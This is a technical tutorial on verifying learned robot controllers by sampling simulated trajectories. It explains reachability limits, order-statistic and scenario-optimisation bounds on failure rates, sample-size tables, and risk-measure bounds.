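# Probabilistic verification of a learned controller by sampling closed-loop trajectories under bounded disturbances

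## The controller, the disturbances and the score of a trajectory

Probabilistic verification by sampling checks how safely a controller runs a machine. A controller is the rule that turns the machine's current state, such as its position, speed and heading, into a command for its motors. An engineer runs the controller many times in a simulator from random starting states, applies random disturbances during each run, scores every run, and derives a statistical guarantee from the scores. The engineer does not need to know how the controller works internally, which makes the method attractive for learned controllers. These are typically neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that optimising a reward gives no formal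 guarantee about the resulting controller, and that failures in a physical machine can have severe consequences.

### The closed loop

The usual mathematical setting divides time into steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and writes x(k) for the state at step k. The system then moves according to

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k) + ξ(k)), with u(k) = u(x(k)).

Here f is the dynamics, or how the machine responds to a command, u is the controller, and ξ(k) is a disturbance added to the command. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) use this form for a mobile robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*. The disturbance comes from a bounded disturbance set E, which might be an interval for each component of the command. Krasowski and colleagues keep E the same at every step and in every state.

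Adding the disturbance to the command accounts for a motor that delivers slightly more or less than the controller commanded, but not for a force that no command could produce, such as a gust that pushes a car sideways. Other formulations cover both by adding the disturbance directly to the change in state.

The controller reacts to the state produced by the last disturbance, and its reaction affects the state on which the next disturbance acts. This arrangement is a closed loop, and the sequence of states x(0), x(1), …, x(T) that it produces is a closed-loop trajectory. The number of steps T is the horizon, and a trajectory does not show what the system does after it.

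Many verification tools check the network by itself, proving that its outputs stay within limits for a given range of inputs. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, note that such a check leaves out the effect of those outputs on the machine. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. The car's current state is safe because it hasn't hit anything yet, but no available command can keep it safe. The mistake happened several steps earlier, so finding it requires examining the whole trajectory.

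If f and u are deterministic, the initial state and the disturbances ξ(0), …, ξ(T−1) determine the entire trajectory, so all of its randomness comes from them.

### Specifications and their scores

"Safe" has to become a precise requirement before anyone can check it. A specification is such a requirement on a trajectory, for example "stay 0.15 m from every obstacle for 30 seconds". A common language for writing specifications is Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. It starts from simple inequalities about the state and joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with timed operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The formula

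always[0,2] (|s| ≤ 2)

requires the signal s to stay between −2 and 2 from now until two seconds from now.

Each STL specification comes with a robustness score ρ, a number computed from one trajectory that is at least zero exactly when the trajectory meets the specification. For the formula above, Krasowski and colleagues use the minimum of 2 − |s| over the two seconds. A signal that peaks at 1.7 scores 0.3. One that peaks at 2.4 scores −0.4, however briefly it stays there, because the minimum registers only the worst moment. (Definitions vary a little between papers. In a common alternative a score of exactly zero settles nothing.)

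The score of a longer formula is computed from the scores of its parts. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum, while "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger. Suppose a boat must come within 1 m of a dock at some point in the next 30 seconds and stay at least 0.15 m from every obstacle throughout. Its score is the smaller of two numbers: the largest value of 1 minus the distance to the dock, and the smallest value of the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.15. Both are in metres, so the score is a margin in metres. If a specification mixes metres with radians per second, the sign of the score still shows whether the trajectory satisfies the specification, but its size depends on how the engineer scaled the parts.

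Timed logic is worth the extra effort because many requirements specify manoeuvres as well as forbidden places, and a list of unsafe states cannot directly express a required manoeuvre. In the robot task of Krasowski and colleagues, for example, whenever the projected paths of the robot and an obstacle come within 0.4 m of each other in the next second, the robot must evade in a prescribed way that depends on their relative positions.

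### A toy system

A one-dimensional example is enough to show most of what follows. The state x is a single number, and

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + ξ(k), with u = −0.02x and |ξ| ≤ 0.1.

At each step, the controller moves the state x 2% closer to zero, and the disturbance then shifts it by at most 0.1 in either direction. Each run starts at x = 0 and lasts 200 steps. The specification is that |x| never exceeds 2.5, and the score is the minimum of 2.5 − |x| over the run, so a run whose largest |x| is 0.9 scores 1.6. In sampled runs, each disturbance is drawn independently and uniformly from [−0.1, 0.1]. This controller is not trained, and it is simple enough that the correct answers can be worked out by hand.

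### Why a proof over every disturbance is hard

The strongest guarantee would be a proof that no sequence of disturbances from E can violate the specification. The standard method is reachability analysis, which tracks the set of all possible states forward in time instead of a single state. Kresse and colleagues call a controller certified safe up to a horizon if a set containing every state the system can visit by then contains no unsafe states. If the set also stops growing, the certificate holds for all time.

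In the toy system, x lies within ±0.1 after the first step. At each later step, the controller shrinks the interval by 2% and the disturbance widens it by 0.1 on each side, which gives ±0.198 after two steps and about ±0.294 after three. By step 200 the interval has reached about ±4.9, well outside ±2.5, so the controller fails the worst-case test.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes computing the exact set as intractable in general for nonlinear dynamics and neural controllers. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, the problem is formally undecidable. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact method, but the complexity of the sets it produces grows with the initial set, the network and the number of steps.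 Practical tools therefore compute a larger, simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the true one, and use it as the input to the next step.

The excess then compounds. Suppose an analysis of the toy system bounds the controller and the dynamics separately. For a state within ±a, the analysis then shows only that the command lies within ±0.02a, and loses the fact that the command always points back towards zero. Each step multiplies the interval by 1.02 instead of the true factor of 0.98, and after 200 steps the computed bound is about ±257, although the state cannot leave ±5. Real tools do much better because they keep track of how the command depends on the state. But because of this effect, failure to certify a controller does not show that it is unsafe, as Kresse and colleagues stress. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak,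 2024) notes a related difficulty, that a controller that acts more often usually performs better but is harder to verify, because it needs more steps to cover the same time.

Cameras and large networks make set propagation harder. No established method describes mathematically the set of all images a camera might produce. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues study an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, but their proof covers a small generative network that replaces the camera and produces images of 8 by 16 grey pixels. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit of network-based reachability at controllers with hundreds of neurons. A modern motion planner has millions, so the paper instead verifies a small tracking controller that follows the planner's output. Set propagation also needs equations, so it cannot be applied to a simulator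 that one can run but not look inside. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, name set propagation's reliance on highly accurate, deterministic models as a basic limitation.

Within those limits, proofs succeed and are getting faster. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a car model with four state variables over 50 steps. For the largest controller, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds; combining it with analysis backwards from the goal or the unsafe states cut that to about 400 seconds for each of the two properties. For an aircraft model with six state variables, ten steps of forward analysis took between 97 and 120 minutes. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes reachable sets over one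 second of flight for a six-dimensional quadrotor model whose controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Kresse and colleagues use networks that compile exactly into Boolean circuits, and repair controllers until they pass verification on three benchmark tasks. These guarantees are for small systems. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) improves on earlier tools but still calls scalability the central obstacle, because the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications.

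There is a way to avoid following the set step by step. One looks for an energy-like function V of the state and proves a single inequality about one step. In the version for bounded disturbances that Li and colleagues present, the inequality is

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(ξ),

where ψ(ξ) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds some v. If v/κ is at most c, a trajectory that starts with V at most c stays there for ever, provided the inequality holds throughout that region and one step cannot leave the box on which the verifier checked it. For the toy system V = |x| works, with κ = 0.02 and v = 0.1, and the bound is 0.1/0.02 = 5 for a run of any length. A related approach proves a safe envelope of commands first and then shows that the network stays inside it; *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, cites collision avoidance in aircraft as an example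 with an infinite-time guarantee. The difficulty moves to finding V or the envelope, which for a complicated machine can be as hard as the original problem.

### The weaker question that sampling answers

As Katz and colleagues observe, a worst-case analysis also flags a state as reachable without indicating how likely the system is to get there, so a system with a minute chance of failure counts as unsafe. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, complain that planning for the worst case can be so conservative that a rescue robot finds no acceptable path through the rubble.

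Sampling estimates how often the specification fails when the starting states and disturbances follow a stated probability distribution, called the sampling distribution. Krasowski and colleagues draw the starting state uniformly from the state space and each disturbance uniformly from E. The result applies only to the chosen distribution. The FABRIC paper says that sampling cannot provide formal guarantees. This is right for claims about every disturbance sequence, since any finite number of runs leaves most sequences untried. Sampling can still support claims about how often failures occur, and it requires only the ability to run the simulator, without access to its internals.

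The runs must be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each uses a new draw from the same distribution and no run influences another. Successive states within a run depend heavily on each other, which is allowed because the condition applies only to whole trajectories. Because of this dependence, 1,000 runs of the toy system provide 1,000 scores, not 200,000 separate pieces of evidence.

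The engineer keeps the lowest score, ρ*, from N such runs. Then, with confidence 1−β, at least a fraction 1−ε of runs from this distribution score ρ* or better. If ρ* is zero or more, at least that fraction of runs also meets the specification.

That sentence contains two probabilities. The first, ε, is an upper limit on the controller's violation probability, which is the chance that a new run drawn from the sampling distribution scores below ρ*. An engineer might also happen to draw N unusually gentle runs and report a bound that is too good, and the second probability, β, limits how often this happens over repeated tests with new draws. So "95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe" means that the controller may fail in up to one run in a hundred, and that up to one test in twenty may give a false statement.

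## How the lowest of N scores becomes a guarantee

For any number r, write V(r) for the probability that a new trajectory from the sampling distribution scores below r. The violation probability of the reported bound is then V(ρ*), where ρ* is the lowest of the N sampled scores. Nobody can read it off those scores, because it depends on the whole distribution. It also changes from one test to the next, because ρ* does. But there is a limit on how often it can be large. For every ε between 0 and 1,

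P[ V(ρ*) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − (1−ε)^N,

where P is the probability over the draw of the N trajectories. With 50 trajectories and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92.3%. So in at least 92.3% of such tests, at least 95% of new trajectories score ρ* or better.

### The proof

Suppose first that no single score has a positive probability, so two trajectories practically never score the same. Then there is a score q, the ε-quantile, such that a new trajectory scores below q with probability exactly ε. The engineer does not know q, but the guarantee does not require its value.

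If ρ* is at or below q, no more than a fraction ε of trajectories score below ρ*, and the statement is true. It can be false only if ρ* is above q, which means all N scores are above q, because ρ* is the lowest of them. A single score is above q with probability 1−ε, and the trajectories are independent, so all N are above q with probability (1−ε)^N. In the example, the statement can be false only if all 50 draws miss the worst 5% of trajectories, which happens with probability 7.7%.

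Scores often tie in practice, for example when an engineer caps the score or records only 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. There may then be no q with exactly a fraction ε of trajectories scoring below it. We can instead define q as the largest number such that a trajectory scores below it with probability at most ε. A trajectory then scores at or below q with probability at least ε, since otherwise q could be a little larger. Each score therefore lies above q with probability at most 1−ε, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

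So ties can only make the procedure more reliable than the formula. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, prove this and show that the formula is exact if and only if the probability that a trajectory scores at or below q equals ε. The gap can be large when scores record only success or failure. If a controller fails in 10% of runs, the 50-run statement with ε = 0.05 is false only when all 50 runs succeed, which happens 0.5% of the time, whereas the formula gives 7.7%.

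The words "or better" are needed because scores can tie. If every trajectory scores exactly 1, then ρ* is 1 and no trajectory scores higher, so a claim that 95% of trajectories score strictly above ρ* would be false in every test.

### Solving for N

To reach confidence 1−β, the engineer needs (1−ε)^N ≤ β. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1−ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

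N ≥ log β / log(1−ε).

For 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs score ρ* or better, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the engineer needs 299 runs. Chen and Zhou show that for continuous scores no smaller number is enough.

Running many more than N trajectories while keeping the same ε makes the bound looser, because the lowest score keeps falling as the sample grows. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) illustrate this in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* with costs, where high values are bad and the largest sample takes the place of ρ*. In each of 30 trials, they drew 5,000 values from a standard normal distribution and used the largest to bound the level that 1% of values exceed, which is about 2.33. All 30 bounds were valid, but even the closest was too high by 0.78. It is better to use extra runs to claim a smaller ε, since the largest of 5,000 draws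 is evidence about events much rarer than one in a hundred.

### Why the size of the system does not enter

The proof uses only the N scores, one per trajectory, so a larger system does not need more runs. A walking robot whose controller has a million weights needs the same number as a boat with two state variables, though each run takes longer. The distribution of the disturbances can be unknown, as long as the simulator draws from it. Akella and colleagues let this distribution vary with the state, the command and the time.

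The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the dimension of the space, even though searching a high-dimensional space usually takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. Bai, Tempo and Fu explain in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* that ε is a share of the whole space, so the bad region that the guarantee tolerates grows with the space.

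The number of samples needed to get close to the true worst case again grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities. Suppose each quantity ranges over an interval of length 1, and the engineer wants one sample within 0.05 of the worst point in every coordinate. With two quantities, the target region is 1% of the space, and 459 samples give 99% confidence that at least one lands in it. With six quantities, the region is one millionth of the space, and the same confidence takes about 4.6 million samples. The lowest of N scores may therefore be far above the lowest possible score.

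An example from Bai and colleagues shows that a probabilistic guarantee can be valid even when the system is known to fail at some points. Their control system has four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5. It is unstable whenever the first parameter equals 0.01, so a worst-case proof cannot cover a box that extends beyond ±0.01. They drew 4,603 random points from the full box, found the system stable at all of them, and concluded with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the box is unstable. This guarantee applies to a box with 6.25 million times the volume of the ±0.01 box. The full box still contains the unstable points where the first parameter is 0.01, but random draws practically never hit them because they form a slice with no thickness.

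### The same result as an optimisation problem

Recent papers on robot verification often derive the theorem from scenario optimization, a method for making decisions under uncertain constraints. It replaces infinitely many possible constraints with N randomly drawn ones and solves the smaller problem. Here that problem is to find the largest number b that satisfies b ≤ ρᵢ for every sampled trajectory i, and the solution is ρ*. A new trajectory violates its constraint if it scores below ρ*, hence the term "violation probability".

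Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), treat problems with d decision variables, provided they are convex, which means roughly that any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. They prove that the violation probability of the solution exceeds ε with probability at most

Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1−ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d−1,

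where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The sum is the chance of fewer than d hits in N independent tries when each try hits with probability ε. For d = 1 only the term (1−ε)^N remains, and Akella and colleagues obtain their verification theorem in this way.

More variables require more samples because the solution adapts to the data. Campi and Garatti call a sampled constraint a support constraint if removing it changes the solution, and a problem with d variables has at most d of them. When the only variable is the bound b, the lowest-scoring trajectory alone determines the solution, and the other N−1 test it. With ten variables, the solution can depend on ten trajectories, which then no longer test it, and a great many different sets of ten could have determined it. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, one variable requires 1,146 samples and ten require 2,942. Campi and Garatti's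 example of fitting the narrowest strip that contains a cloud of random points has three variables (the strip's slope, height and width) and requires about 1,650.

The guarantee requires fresh trajectories, drawn after training has fixed the network's weights. Verification then has only one decision variable, however many weights the network has. If training used the same trajectories, each weight would count as a decision variable. For a network with 10,000 weights and ε = 0.01, the formula would then require more than a million trajectories, and it still would not apply, because training a neural network is not a convex problem.

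### Where the result comes from

The rule is much older than its use on robots. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a paper on the sample sizes needed to set tolerance limits, which enclose a stated share of a population. Wilks (1948), in *Order statistics*, later surveyed the wider field. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits* tabulates the sample size needed to be confident that a given share of any continuous population lies above the smallest sampled value, and credits the general procedure to Wilks. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, extended tolerance limits to populations with ties.

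Control engineers took up the idea in the 1990s, after theorists had shown that several worst-case problems in their field were computationally intractable. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1996) derived the sample size for systems with bounded uncertainty, and the journal version followed in 1997. Khargonekar and Tikku independently found the same bound in 1996. This early work dealt mainly with unknown constants of the machine rather than disturbances that change at every step. The new bound requires far fewer samples than the classical Chernoff bound because it applies to an easier problem. Estimating a failure probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence requires 18,445 samples under the Chernoff bound, while showing with the same confidence that at most 1% of outcomes are worse than the worst one sampled requires 299.

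In 2022, Akella and colleagues applied the rule to the robustness scores of whole trajectories. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) point out that this is a special case of a bound statisticians have known since 1945. They add that many practitioners seem unaware of it and that some recent papers use weaker bounds.

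### What the two probabilities refer to

The confidence 1−β describes the procedure. Once a test is over, ρ* is a fixed number and the violation probability either is or is not below ε, so 92.3% is not the probability that this particular controller is good.

Suppose a laboratory wants controllers that fail in at most 5% of runs, and approves any that completes 50 runs without a failure. If it tests 1,000 controllers that each fail in 6% of runs, about 45 will pass, since 0.94^50 is about 4.5%, and every approval will be wrong. The guarantee still holds, because it limits only how often an unacceptable controller passes, which Vincent and colleagues call the false acceptance rate. The share of approved controllers that are unacceptable depends on which controllers the laboratory tests.

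Calculating the probability that this controller is good requires a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about its failure probability before the test. Suppose every failure probability between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. After 50 successes in 50 runs, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 1 − 0.95^51, or 92.7%, that the failure probability is at most 5%. This is close to the 92.3% confidence because of the prior used, and a different prior can give a very different result. Suppose experience shows that nine in ten controllers from some training method fail in 6% of runs and the rest fail in 1%. After the same 50 successes, the probability that the controller is one of those that fail in 1% of runs is only about 60%.

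Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guaranteed error rates to predictions, replaces the two probabilities with one. Nothing distinguishes the next trajectory from the N already sampled, so each of the N+1 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The next trajectory therefore scores below ρ* with probability at most 1/(N+1), or about 2% for N = 50. Vincent and colleagues note that the trajectories need only be exchangeable, a weaker condition than independence, which means that their order carries no information.

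The 2% is an average over all the tests the engineer might have run. In a test with unusually gentle draws the violation probability is higher, and for continuous scores it exceeds 5% in 7.7% of tests, the most the theorem allows. The average matters to someone who tests a controller and then runs it once. A company that tests a controller once and then runs it 100,000 times faces the violation probability from that one test on every run, so it needs the confidence statement. Proschan long ago drew this distinction for intervals built from a mean and a standard deviation, separating those that cover a given share of the population on average from those that cover at least that share in most samples.

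The other probability, ε, also averages over everything that is random within a run. Akella and colleagues show that if the starting state and the controller's settings (such as its goal) are drawn uniformly and nothing else is random, ε limits the share of starts and settings that lead to failure. With random disturbances, each start counts in proportion to its chance of failing. A controller that always fails from 2% of starting states and never from the rest has the same 2% failure probability as one that fails 2% of the time from every starting state. An engineer can't distinguish these cases from the lowest score, but can look at where any observed failures began.

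### A test on simulated robots

Akella and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely. Three robots share a 2 m by 1.2 m arena, and each drives towards its own goal while a safety filter adjusts the commands to prevent collisions. The robots must stay at least 0.15 m apart for 30 seconds and come within 0.1 m of their goals in that time. The score is the smaller of the two margins, in metres. Starting positions and goals are random but at least 0.45 m apart.

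The researchers chose ε = 0.0275 and β = 10⁻⁶, for which the formula gives N = 496, and ran 500 trajectories. The lowest score was 0.0103. Since this is positive, they could state with 99.9999% confidence that at least 97.25% of trajectories meet the specification. Of 20,000 further trajectories, 0.13% scored below 0.0103. When they repeated the procedure 50 times, at most 1.14% of trajectories scored below the bound, within the 2.75% allowed, so all 50 statements were true.

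Fifty true statements are weak evidence for a confidence of 99.9999%, because a procedure that failed once in a thousand tests would also pass 50 repetitions about 95% of the time. The sizes of the shares below the bound give a sharper check. For continuous scores, the violation probability exceeds any value v with probability exactly (1−v)^N. With N = 500, the share below the bound should average 0.2%, and the largest of 50 shares should typically be around 0.9%. The largest observed share, 1.14%, fits this prediction well.

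In one repetition the bound was −2.26. The resulting statement was true, since at least 97.25% of runs did score −2.26 or better, but it certified nothing, because a run can score −2.26 or better and still break the specification. (The value itself is odd. The separation margin cannot fall below −0.15, and no two points in the arena are more than 2.33 m apart, so under the definition above no score should be lower than about −2.23.)

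A controller can meet its target and still get a negative bound. If one run in a thousand fails, the failure rate is far below the permitted 2.75%, but 39% of batches of 500 runs contain at least one failure and so produce a negative bound. A test based on the lowest score allows no failures, so engineers also use tests that allow a few.

To check that dimension does not matter, Akella and colleagues doubled the number of robots to six, which raises the number of random starting values and goal coordinates from 15 to 30. They kept N at 500. Over 50 repetitions, the largest share of runs below the bound was 1.455%, again within 2.75%. This is somewhat high, since in theory a maximum that large has about a 3% chance, but it does not suggest that the guarantee fails. For six robots, they report the highest of the 50 bounds, 0.037, but not the lowest, so it is unclear how many repetitions certified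 the controller.

### How bad the remaining runs can be

Suppose 299 runs of the toy system from the previous section give a lowest score of 1.35. The engineer can then be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs score below 1.35. This result doesn't limit how far below 1.35 those runs can score. The worst disturbances push x to ±4.91 by step 200, which breaks the specification and gives the lowest possible score, −2.41.

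The theorem bounds what finance calls the value-at-risk. For a cost, the value-at-risk at level ε is the smallest amount that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 1−ε. If the cost is the negative of the score, −ρ* is an upper bound on its value-at-risk. Conditional value-at-risk accounts for costs beyond that level by averaging over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. Akella and colleagues' 2024 survey of risk in robotics uses the example of a portfolio's mean return in the worst 5% of scenarios. For a robot, it would be the mean score of the worst 1% of runs, which distinguishes a controller whose failures are grazes from one whose failures are full-speed crashes.

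No number of samples can bound this average without some prior knowledge of how bad the worst outcomes are. Vincent and colleagues explain why with an adversarial construction. A controller might score 1 in every run except one in a million, where it scores minus one billion. A batch of 299 runs will miss the bad run 99.97% of the time and contain only ones. Yet the average score of the worst 1% of runs is about −100,000, and lowering the rare score further would reduce that average without limit while the typical batch stayed the same. The value-at-risk doesn't have this problem because it depends on how often low scores occur, not on how low they are.

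A known floor solves the problem. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, use one to bound the overall average. In terms of scores, if no run can score below some value m, then with confidence 1−β,

average score ≥ (1−ε)·ρ* + ε·m.

At least a fraction 1−ε of runs score ρ* or better, and the rest score at least m. For the toy system, the average score is therefore at least 0.99 × 1.35 − 0.01 × 2.41, or about 1.31. The same reasoning bounds the average over a tail wider than ε. Of the worst 10% of runs, at least nine tenths score 1.35 or better and the others score at least −2.41, so their average is at least 0.97. For the worst 1%, the bound is only the floor, −2.41.

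Vincent and colleagues bound the conditional value-at-risk by combining the known floor with a group of the worst sampled scores, instead of the lowest alone. Their method relies on an error band that is equally wide for common and rare scores, so small tails require many runs. At 95% confidence, it takes 14,979 runs before the bound for the worst 1% rises above the known floor.

In the toy system, the floor comes from the worst-case interval, which is easy to compute. For a complicated machine, it may have to come from physical limits on the state. If those limits don't provide a floor, Vincent and colleagues suggest clipping the score at a chosen value. The bound then holds for the clipped score, which treats all runs below that value the same. With a clip at −1, for example, a crash that would have scored −50 counts as −1.

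## What confidence and a smaller failure rate cost in trajectories

If the engineer rejects any controller that fails even one of its N runs, the formula from the previous section, N ≥ log β / log(1−ε), gives the number of trajectories needed. The column headings below are confidence levels, 1−β.

| Quantile level ε | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 59 | 90 | 270 |
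| 0.01 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |

Requiring a smaller failure rate ε increases the number of runs N much more than requiring higher confidence 1−β does. For small ε, log(1−ε) is close to −ε, so N is close to ln(1/β)/ε, or about 3/ε at 95% confidence. Each additional run multiplies by 1−ε the chance that a controller failing at rate ε passes verification. With ε = 0.01, about 229 more runs make that chance ten times smaller, whatever it was before. Moving from 95% to 99.9999% confidence makes β 50,000 times smaller but takes only 4.6 times as many runs. Making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many, because the failures to be ruled out turn up a tenth as often.

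A finished test supports more than one pair of numbers. Once N is fixed, every pair on the curve β = (1−ε)^N is valid. For 299 runs without a failure, the curve passes through these points:

| Confidence | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate is at most | 0.23% | 0.77% | 1.00% | 1.53% | 2.28% | 4.52% |

A claimed failure rate therefore means little without its confidence level, because the same 299 runs could support a claim of "at most 0.23%" or "at most 4.52%".

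### Rejecting a good controller

A test that allows no failures can reject a controller that meets the requirement, and the confidence level does not limit how often this happens. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most 5%, which takes 59 runs without a failure to establish at 95% confidence. A controller that fails in 1% of runs meets this requirement, but it completes all 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time (0.99^59 ≈ 0.55), so the test rejects it 45% of the time.

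Allowing a few failures requires more runs, but it makes a controller whose true failure rate is well below ε more likely to pass. Passing any test in the table below gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most ε = 0.05. The last three columns show the chance of passing at different true failure rates.

| Failures allowed | N | Fails in 1% of runs | Fails in 3% | Fails in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
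| 0 | 59 | 55% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 23% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 28% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 208 | 98% | 41% | 4.9% |

The chance of passing at a failure rate of exactly 5% stays near β in every row because the tests were calibrated that way, and the improvement appears in the 1% column.

The same idea works for scores. Instead of the lowest score, the engineer reports the rth-lowest as the bound. The statement that at least a fraction 1−ε of runs score this or better then has confidence 1−β if

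Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1−ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, r−1, is at most β.

The proof is almost the same. The statement can be false only if fewer than r of the N scores lie at or below the ε-quantile. Each score lies there with probability at least ε, independently of the others, so the chance of error is at most the sum. If the rth-lowest score is zero or more, at most r−1 runs have failed, so a bound based on that score corresponds to a test that allows r−1 failures.

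This also tightens the bound from 5,000 normal draws in the previous section. At 95% confidence, the condition allows the 39th-largest draw to serve as the bound instead of the largest. That draw is typically about 2.42, compared with 2.33 for the level that 1% of values exceed.

Solving the condition for N requires a short computer search. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a formula that is always sufficient:

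N ≥ (1/ε) · [ (r−1) + ln(1/β) + √(2(r−1)·ln(1/β)) ].

The first term is the number of runs in which a controller failing at rate ε would fail r−1 times on average, and the other two terms add a margin for chance. The formula overestimates the number of runs needed when r is small. With two failures allowed and ε = β = 0.05, it gives 170 runs, when the exact requirement is 124. The relative overestimate shrinks as r grows.

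Alamo and colleagues also show how badly a test that allows no failures can work when no design is perfect. In their example, a design has one adjustable number θ between 0 and 1, the uncertain quantity w is uniform between −0.08 and 1, and the design fails whenever θ exceeds w. The best choice, θ = 0, fails 7.4% of the time, which meets the requirement of at most 10%. At their confidence of 99.99%, a test that allows no failures takes 88 samples, and the best design passes it only about once in 900 attempts, so a search using this test would keep rejecting that design. With roughly 2,700 samples and the matching number of allowed failures, the best design would pass about 80% of the time.

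Vincent and colleagues checked how often controllers pass the test on a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant. A run succeeded if the height of the robot's torso stayed between 0.5 and 1 throughout, and the requirement was success in at least 70% of runs, tested at 80% confidence. They generated 20 random command sequences as controllers and gave each one a ten-run test 1,000 times. The share of tests that each controller passed closely followed the binomial prediction, and no controller that missed the requirement passed more than 20% of its tests. With only ten runs, the test allows one failure, so a controller that fails in 25% of runs passes only 24% of the time, even though it meets the requirement. With 500 runs, it would pass about 94% of the time.

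The closer a controller's failure rate is to the limit, the more runs it takes to show that the rate is below it. In *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing controllers whose vendors do not reveal their internals, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tabulate the number of runs needed for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. A controller that fails once needs 77 runs in total to pass, an observed failure rate of 1.3%. One that fails ten times needs 306 (3.3%), and one that fails 100 times needs 2,275 (4.4%). The number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the failure rate and the limit. At 95% confidence, a controller that fails in 1% of runs has an 87% chance of passing with 124 runs, but one that fails in 4.6% needs about 18,000 runs for an 80% chance. It is therefore worth estimating the failure rate in a small pilot before choosing N, and then testing on fresh trajectories.

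### Counting failures after the test

The engineer can also run N trajectories, count the failures, and compute an upper limit on the failure probability, without deciding in advance how many failures to allow. Clopper and Pearson published the standard method in 1934. If K runs fail, their upper limit is the largest failure probability for which the chance of K or fewer failures in N runs is at least β. Three failures in 300 runs, an observed rate of 1%, give an upper limit of about 2.6% at 95% confidence. With no failures, the limit is 1 − β^(1/N), which is the curve tabulated above for N = 299.

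The limit is valid for every N and every true failure probability. GS and colleagues avoid the better-known Wald interval, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate, because its actual confidence can fall far below the stated one when the failure probability is near zero or one. After a test without failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald interval contains only a failure probability of zero.

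The Clopper–Pearson limit and the rth-lowest score always agree on whether enough runs meet the specification. The score also shows by how much the runs met it, so it is more informative when a meaningful score is available.

Both methods assume that the engineer fixed N before the test. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding runs only while certification still looks feasible, but this weakens the guarantee if the engineer uses limits calculated for a fixed N. Suppose an engineer accepts a controller after 59 runs with no failures. If it fails during those runs, the engineer continues to 93 runs and accepts it with one failure in total, or otherwise continues to 124 and accepts it with two. A controller that fails in exactly 5% of runs then passes 9.3% of the time instead of 5%. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool that combines testing with mathematical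 proof, fixes the number of tests in advance to avoid this problem.

### Why general-purpose bounds need more runs

Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead. For pass-or-fail runs it gives, with confidence 1−β,

failure probability ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

If no run fails and ε = β = 0.05, the square root has to shrink to 0.05, which takes 600 runs instead of 59. With ε = 0.01 and the same β, it takes 14,979 instead of 299. The number of runs grows with 1/ε², so the disadvantage grows when safety requires a smaller failure rate.

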